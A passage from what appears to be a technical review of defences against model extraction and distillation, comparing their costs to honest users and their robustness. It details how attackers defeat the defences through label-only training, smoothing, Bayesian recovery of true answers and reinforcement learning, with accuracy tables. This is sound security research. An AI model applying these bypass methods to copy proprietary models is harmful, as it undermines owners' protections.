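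Milder settings do much less harm. Dao and colleagues asked a language model to rate the fluency of GSM8K traces from 1 to 100. From the mildest setting to the strongest, the average scores were 96.4, 88.5, 64.5 and 36.6 for antidistillation sampling and 97.5, 94.1, 87.5 and 79.3 for the adapter. The adapter's higher scores may come partly from how the researchers sampled, since they generally used lower temperatures for it and restricted it to the 50 most probable tokens. The adapter can also break down, and one published trace from its strongest setting consists of about a thousand blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

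Fluent text can also contain bad reasoning. Dao and colleagues checked traces for 50 problems by hand, at settings where the owner's model was about 79% accurate, without knowing which defence had produced each trace. They judged 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of those from antidistillation sampling to be fully valid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues had a language model rate traces for MATH problems from 1 to 5. The original traces averaged 4.01, the traces they rewrote 3.83, those from antidistillation sampling 2.71 and those from DOGe 2.40. The score for rewriting is hard to trust. The instruction for rewriting was to make the text obscure to non-specialists, which many customers are, and a language model that reads technical prose easily is a poor judge of how much harder such text is for them.

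Deleting sentences leaves the remaining text unchanged, but may leave little of it. On GSM8K, where traces are short, a language model's rating of TARS fell from 4.68 to 1.73 out of 5 as the number of deleted sentences rose from 5 to 15. Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the altered traces can differ statistically from normal ones. The limit is km log(1/γ), where k is the number of deletions, m is how many earlier tokens the model takes into account, and γ is the lowest probability it gives to any token. With k = 10, m = 100 and γ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 11,500, which is far too high to guarantee that the changes are hard to detect.

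### Computing cost

Antidistillation sampling runs the proxy twice for every token. Dao and colleagues measured the cost on an Nvidia H100 graphics card, in batches of 64 answers:

| Method | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 20.1 GB |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 39.3 GB |
| Logit adapter | 31.5 s | 708.3 | 20.2 GB |

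Antidistillation sampling also generated nearly twice as many tokens per batch, about 41,000 compared with 21,000 (calculated by multiplying time by speed). Much of the extra time was therefore spent generating longer, and probably repetitive, text. The slowdown per token is about what one would expect, since two passes through a 3-billion-parameter proxy add 6 billion parameters' worth of computation to that of the owner's 7-billion-parameter model. The same proxy would add very little to the computation of a commercial model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

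DOGe only replaces the weights of an existing layer, so it adds no computation per query. Rewriting requires a second model to regenerate each trace, and the customer can't see any text until the first trace is finished. TARS also edits after generation, but it needs only one more forward pass through the owner's model.

### When the proxy differs from the copy

The proxy needs the same vocabulary as the owner's model, because antidistillation sampling adds a value to each token's log-probability and the other two proxy methods compare distributions token by token. Li et al. and Dao et al. say a different vocabulary would require extra machinery. The attacker doesn't need a matching vocabulary and can train any model on plain text. The defences still harmed Llama and Gemma copies, which split text into tokens differently from the Qwen proxies.

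The choice of proxy within a family seems to matter little. Li and colleagues found that a second proxy changed the copy's accuracy by less than one point. Dao and colleagues got a similar trade-off after replacing their 1.5-billion-parameter proxy with one twice as large.

A more revealing test is to compare copies that resemble the proxy with copies that don't. Dao and colleagues trained three different copies on the same GSM8K traces, at an owner's accuracy of about 90% for the mildest setting and 65% for the strongest. These are single runs:

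| Copy | Antidistillation sampling, mildest | Antidistillation sampling, strongest | Adapter, mildest | Adapter, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 54.3% | 78.6% | 67.7% |

Antidistillation sampling used Qwen2.5-3B as its proxy, the same model that the copy in the last row started from. The proxy's Jacobian and outputs were therefore identical to that copy's at the start of its training, a match no real owner could expect. Yet between the mildest and the strongest setting, this copy lost 23.4 points, hardly more than the Llama copy's 22.4. The adapter, whose proxy was a smaller Qwen model, harmed the Qwen copy less than the Llama copy.

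Qwen2.5-3B is already good at mathematics, which may make it harder to damage and hide some of the benefit of a matching proxy. If that doesn't explain the result, the result suggests that most of the harm comes from training on bad text, which would hurt almost any student, rather than from accurately estimating the student's gradients.

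## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

Most published figures for these defences come from tests in which the attacker trains on the altered answers exactly as they arrive. An attacker who suspects a defence can instead discard the probabilities, estimate the true answers, or continue training the copy on other data. When researchers test against such attackers, the protection usually shrinks, and in some cases it almost disappears.

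### The standard test

Researchers usually train the owner's model, apply each defence at several strengths to alter the model's answers to a set of queries, and train a fresh copy on each set of altered answers. They then plot the copy's accuracy on the owner's test set against the harm to honest users. An ideal defence would leave the owner's model as accurate as before and the copy no better than guessing.

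Orekondy and colleagues measured how much MAD degrades the owner's model by its loss of accuracy and by the L1 distance between its true and altered answers. They also tracked the copy's accuracy as the number of queries grew, and concluded that MAD makes an attacker's queries 10 to 100 times less efficient.

Almost any alteration does some harm to a copy, so a defence has to beat cruder methods. One baseline adds random noise to the logits, within a limit, before turning them back into probabilities. Another, DP-SGD, leaves the answers alone and adds noise while training the owner's model. Developers normally use it to protect individual training examples. In one comparison, MAD held the copy below 70% accuracy while lowering the owner's accuracy by about one point. The paper gives 39% for DP-SGD and 56.4% for random noise. It doesn't make clear whether these are the accuracies that remained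 or the points lost, but either way both baselines reduced the owner's accuracy far more than MAD did.

### Why one measure of cost is not enough

An owner can make answers much less informative without changing any labels. For example, dividing all the logits by five turns the posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.407, 0.317, 0.276). Accuracy stays the same, but the L1 distance between the two posteriors is 0.59, and the model now appears to be close to guessing. Mazeika and colleagues point out that accuracy is therefore easy to game.

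Reverse Sigmoid, one of the older defences that Mazeika and colleagues compared, passes each posterior through a function that can give the same output for different inputs, so the attacker can't recover the original exactly. Judged by the owner's accuracy, it looks excellent, because the top class usually stays the same and the owner loses almost nothing while the copy's error rises steeply. But its L1 distance was above 1 at every accuracy loss they tabulated, and they left those results out. At an average distance of 0.5, it did about as well on the CIFAR tasks as moving probability to a random wrong class. On CUB200 it did worse than the random choice, by 4.8 points against one attacker and 7.4 against the other.

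L1 distance also doesn't measure how widely a defence spreads probability across the wrong classes. If the owner's model is certain of one class out of ten and the budget is 1, the owner can move half the probability to a single wrong class or spread it evenly over all nine. The distance is the same, but the entropy, which measures how undecided an answer is, is 1 bit in the first case and about 2.6 bits in the second. Orekondy and colleagues found a similar contrast on MNIST at a distance of 1. Answers under Reverse Sigmoid averaged 3.02 bits, about as undecided as an even choice among eight digits, and those under MAD-argmax averaged 1.79 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three to four. Which is worse depends on the customer, because a flat answer gives little information and a peaked one points to a particular wrong class.

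A few answers can also change greatly without moving the average much. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Caltech256, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the owner's accuracy by only 1.5 points, but its largest L1 distance was 2, the maximum possible. Most customers would notice nothing, but one with an unusual photograph could receive an answer unrelated to the true one.

A more direct approach is to test the altered answers on a task that customers use them for. Tang and colleagues used the top probability to pick out images unlike the owner's training data, such as pictures of textures sent to a classifier of objects. They scored this by the probability that the detector ranks a random ordinary image above a random unusual one, so 0.5 is chance. Under their defence ModelGuard-S, which gives similar images a shared answer, the score stayed at 0.8 or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases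 above 0.7 for budgets up to 1.5. Bare labels always score 0.5, because every answer then looks equally certain. A prospective user of MAD or GRAD² would learn much more from this measurement than from an L1 distance.

### Attackers who keep only the labels

An attacker can most simply get round an altered posterior by keeping only its top-1 label and training on that. Orekondy and colleagues call this the attacker's best strategy against MAD. Against MAD-argmax and Reverse Sigmoid, the two defences that leave the top-1 label unchanged, it recovered up to 100% of the copy's original accuracy. Plain MAD still reduced the copy's accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 because some of its labels are wrong. Honest customers who submitted the same images would receive the same wrong labels.

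Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² against the label attack, using knowledge-limited attackers on both CIFAR tasks. Copies trained on labels had a higher error than copies trained on full posteriors when the defence was weak, and a lower error when it was strong. The researchers conclude that GRAD² is robust, since the label attack did worse in most settings, but this underestimates the attacker. Labels contain less information than posteriors even without a defence, so an attacker facing a weak defence would keep using the posteriors. An attacker with a few hundred labelled images could train both copies and keep the better one. GRAD² should therefore be scored at each budget by the accuracy of the better copy, which limits how much it gains from a larger budget.

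The *MISLEADER* figures from 2025 are less favourable, since neither MAD nor GRAD² lowered the accuracy of copies trained on labels by as much as one point. The two defences must have changed few labels on the attackers' queries, or changed them in ways that averaged out.

Tang and colleagues found a stronger way to use labels, known as smoothing. The attacker sends several distorted versions of each image and averages the answers. An image near the border between two classes gets one label for some versions and another for the rest, so the average recovers some of the information that a single label leaves out. Smoothing takes more queries, but it works against an owner who returns only labels.

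This sets a limit for every defence that preserves the top-1 label on each query, however cleverly it alters the other probabilities. The attacker can always throw those probabilities away and average the labels. The last column, calculated from Tang and colleagues' results, shows the most that such a defence could have cost this attacker:

| Owner's task | Best copy, no defence | Copy from single labels | Copy from averaged labels | Largest possible loss |
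|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 72.5% | 75.8% | 7.2 points |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 18.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 4.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 1.7 points |

An owner who promises correct labels therefore has almost no defence left on a ten-class task, but can gain more from defending on CUB200.

### Repeated queries and changes to training

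An attacker can also defeat random alterations by averaging. If the owner adds fresh noise that averages zero to every answer, an attacker who sends the same image 100 times and averages the replies cuts the typical error to a tenth. MAD with a fixed surrogate doesn't have this weakness, because it always gives the same image the same altered answer.

Orekondy and colleagues tried repeated queries on CIFAR-10, first with identical images and then with randomly cropped and mirrored ones. Keeping only the labels worked better than either version, and better than changing the copy's optimiser or architecture.

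If queries arrive gradually, GRAD² needs a surrogate that changes over time. Such a surrogate would be more exposed, because the same image could receive different altered answers at different times, and an attacker could compare them to learn something about the true answer.

Tang and colleagues measured a leak of this kind in a trial version of ModelGuard-S whose replies shifted as queries accumulated. They sent each of 50,000 images twice. Depending on the task, between 393 and 2,443 replies changed, and for those images the average of the two replies was 31% to 46% closer to the true answer than the first reply alone. Because fewer than 5% of replies changed, they judged the leak too small to affect a copy's accuracy. They still removed it by always giving a repeated query the same reply.

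An owner using GRAD² could do the same by storing the first answer to each image. But a slightly cropped image would not match the stored one, so the attacker could still collect several different answers for nearly the same image.

### Attacks that estimate the true answers

An attacker who knows how a defence works can apply it to posteriors of their own and see how it alters them. They can then use the pattern to estimate the true posteriors behind the owner's replies, and train the copy on those estimates. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), a watermarking proposal, describes such recovery as the general way to bypass defences that perturb answers, and counts GRAD² among them.

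Tang and colleagues tested several versions. In D-DAE, the attacker trains a neural network to turn altered answers into clean ones. In the Bayesian attack that Tang and colleagues designed, the attacker builds a large table of possible true answers paired with their altered versions, finds the entries whose altered version is close to the model's reply, and averages the corresponding true answers. With a complete table, this average would have the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

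The table shows the accuracy of copies made with 50,000 photographs. MAD kept the top-1 label, and both defences had a budget of 1:

| Owner's task | No defence | MAD, answers used directly | MAD, D-DAE | MAD, Bayesian attack | ModelGuard-S, answers used directly | ModelGuard-S, strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
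| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 57.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 85.4% |

The Bayesian attack brought copies to within 0.7 points of what they reached without any defence. On CUB200, it removed nearly all of a 21-point loss. It had much the same effect on Reverse Sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation, so the weakness is not specific to defences that use gradients. Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found the same pattern for MAD. Copies scored 84.6% when the attacker used the answers directly, 87.2% after recovery and 87.4% without a defence. The Bayesian attack also produced the best CIFAR-10 copy against their own defence, QUEEN.

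Recovery works so well because MAD's altered answer is a blend of the true answer and one corner of the region the solver searches. Someone who knew the corner and the budget could subtract the corner's contribution and recover the original, even if the alteration was large.

Tang and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound. If h is the uncertainty that remains about each probability once the attacker has seen the altered answers (a differential entropy, measured in natural units), the average squared error of any recovery method is at least

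exp(2h) / (2πe)

When the altered answer determines the true one, h is minus infinity and the bound is zero. As written, the bound uses all K probabilities and is therefore always zero, because the last probability follows from the others. Leaving out one class fixes this. The bound depends on how many different true answers could have produced the same altered answer, not on how far the update turns.

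With ModelGuard-S, the owner keeps an ordered list of answers for each top-1 label. A new query gets the first answer on the list that is close enough to its true posterior to stay within the budget. If there is none, the owner returns the true posterior and adds it to the end of the list. Many different posteriors therefore produce the same reply, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. The method uses no surrogate and adds very little computation.

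MAD beat ModelGuard-S on three of the four tasks when the attacker used the answers directly, but ModelGuard-S won on all four under the strongest attack on each defence. An owner who tested without recovery attacks would have chosen the wrong defence.

The published figures for ModelGuard-S still slightly overstate its protection. Its replies keep the top-1 label, so an attacker could keep only the labels and average them over distorted images. This gives the same training data as attacking an owner who returns only labels. That attack reached 75.8% on Caltech256, 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on CIFAR-10. All three are higher than the best result Tang and colleagues report against ModelGuard-S, because they tried the two tricks only separately.

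A real owner would probably do a little better than MAD does in the table. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can reproduce the alteration for any true answer. Reproducing MAD's alteration exactly requires the surrogate, and an owner could keep the surrogate's random weights secret, though it is unknown how much this would help. Chen and colleagues also note that recovery attacks need many extra models, at a non-negligible cost. This would deter a casual customer more than a company that wants to avoid training its own model from scratch.

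GRAD² appears in neither set of recovery experiments. Judging by its arithmetic, it seems to have a similar weakness at small budgets, because it moves a fixed amount of probability from one class to another, and an attacker who knew the two classes could move it back. At larger budgets it reduces the probability of some classes to zero, so different posteriors can produce the same answer. It also changes labels, which the recovery attack would have to correct. EMMA multiplies every posterior by one fixed matrix, so it should be easier to undo for an attacker who learns the matrix, if the matrix has an inverse.

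### Further training after distillation

Language-model developers usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions to each problem and training makes the ones with correct answers more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a realistic attacker would do the same, and that earlier tests stopped too soon.

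They tested this on antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues that favours tokens expected to harm a proxy student. The owner's model was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the copy started from one with 0.5 billion, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. They set the defence to three strengths, which lowered the owner's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. A second experiment used a Llama copy with 3 billion parameters, a larger owner's model and harder problems, at the two milder strengths only. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

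| Traces used to train the copy | Qwen copy, before | Qwen copy, after | Llama copy, before | Llama copy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Owner loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Owner loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Owner loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

At the milder defence strengths, the Qwen copy was initially 3.1 and 7.3 points worse than a copy trained on undefended traces, but both gaps vanished after reinforcement learning. At the highest strength, a gap of about six points remained, but the owner's model also lost most of its ability.

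Reinforcement learning can repair this damage because it only needs the copy to succeed occasionally. If a badly taught copy solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty, training can make successful attempts more common and the bad habits rarer. Javaheri and colleagues found more generally that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

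The first row of the table weakens this result a good deal, though. A Qwen copy that never saw the owner's traces reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, and undefended traces raised that by only 0.3 points. With so little benefit to remove, almost any mild defence would have appeared to fail. On Minerva Math, one of the three problem sets, undefended traces added 2.5 points, and the copies at the two milder strengths kept nearly all of that gain. On GSM8K, undefended traces lowered the copy's score by 2.9 points. Differences of this size could partly be chance.

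In the Llama experiment, the attacker had more to gain from the traces, and the result was the opposite. After reinforcement learning, a copy trained on undefended traces scored 3.6 points higher than a copy that used no traces. Copies trained on defended traces scored two to three points lower than the copy that used none, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the owner's model. The gap between the defended and undefended copies also grew during reinforcement learning, from 1.4 points to 5.6 at the milder defence strength and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the stronger one.

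Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama copy may simply have had a worse teacher. They may well be right, and a control could use traces from an undefended model that is equally inaccurate. If those traces do the same lasting harm, the choice of tokens contributed nothing. They also argue that few companies would accept even a 10% loss, which seems to me a stronger objection than the one in their title. In their experiments, reinforcement learning erased the effect of a defence in some cases but not in others.

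Reinforcement learning of this kind needs problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, so an attacker who wants a model's style of legal or medical advice cannot repair a damaged copy as easily.

### What a sound test needs

The main tests each cover a different part of what an attacker could do:

| Test | How the attacker adapts | Copies | Training after distillation | Costs to users |
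|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD, 2020 | Labels only, repeated queries, other optimisers | Four architectures | None | Accuracy, L1 distance |
| GRAD², 2022 | Labels only | Two architectures | None | Accuracy, average L1 distance |
| ModelGuard comparison, 2024 | Labels, smoothing, recovery of true answers | Same architecture as the owner's model | None | Accuracy, maximum L1 distance, detection of unusual images |
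| Antidistillation sampling, 2026 retest | Reinforcement learning | Same family as the proxy, and a different one | Yes | Owner's accuracy |

A sound test would give the attacker full knowledge of the method and withhold only what an owner could realistically keep secret, such as the surrogate's weights. It would then report the best copy from any attack or combination of attacks. It should also run every attack on the undefended model first, because a poorly run attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues' smoothing attack produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 61.2% accuracy under MAD, but it reached only 65.4% with no defence, compared with 87.4% for plain training. Tang and colleagues' version of smoothing reached 87.9% without a defence, so the attack itself was sound and the poor result probably came from how Chen and colleagues ran it.

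The choice of queries can mislead in the same way. Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with 1,000 images and generates the rest by altering them. On CUB200, that attacker's copy reached 28.5% accuracy without a defence, and no attack raised it above 11.5% under MAD. MAD therefore cut this copy's accuracy by more than half even against adaptive attacks, but an attacker with ordinary photographs reached 71.2% against the same defended model. Researchers should test the strongest query set an attacker could plausibly collect and mix its queries with those of honest customers, since live traffic would train the surrogate on both.

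The copy should differ from the surrogate in more than architecture. Attackers also choose their own starting weights, learning rates and length of training, and a defence tuned to a 50-epoch schedule may fail against a 200-epoch one. Orekondy and colleagues scored their copies without further fine-tuning, but an attacker with a few hundred correctly labelled images could train a copied classifier further on them, much as the language-model attacker continues with reinforcement learning. The comparison should include a model that gets the same extra training but none of the owner's answers, because the owner can protect only what the copy gains over that model.

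To measure the defence's effect on users, a test needs to report the accuracy of the owner's model, the average and largest changes to an answer, and results on at least one task that depends on the model's probabilities. For text, it also needs to report readability and response time. It could easily include how many labels the defence changes on the attacker's queries and how many on honest customers' queries. These counts would show directly whether the attacker's copy is worse because of deflected updates or ordinary wrong answers, and whether the defence harms honest customers with unusual images.
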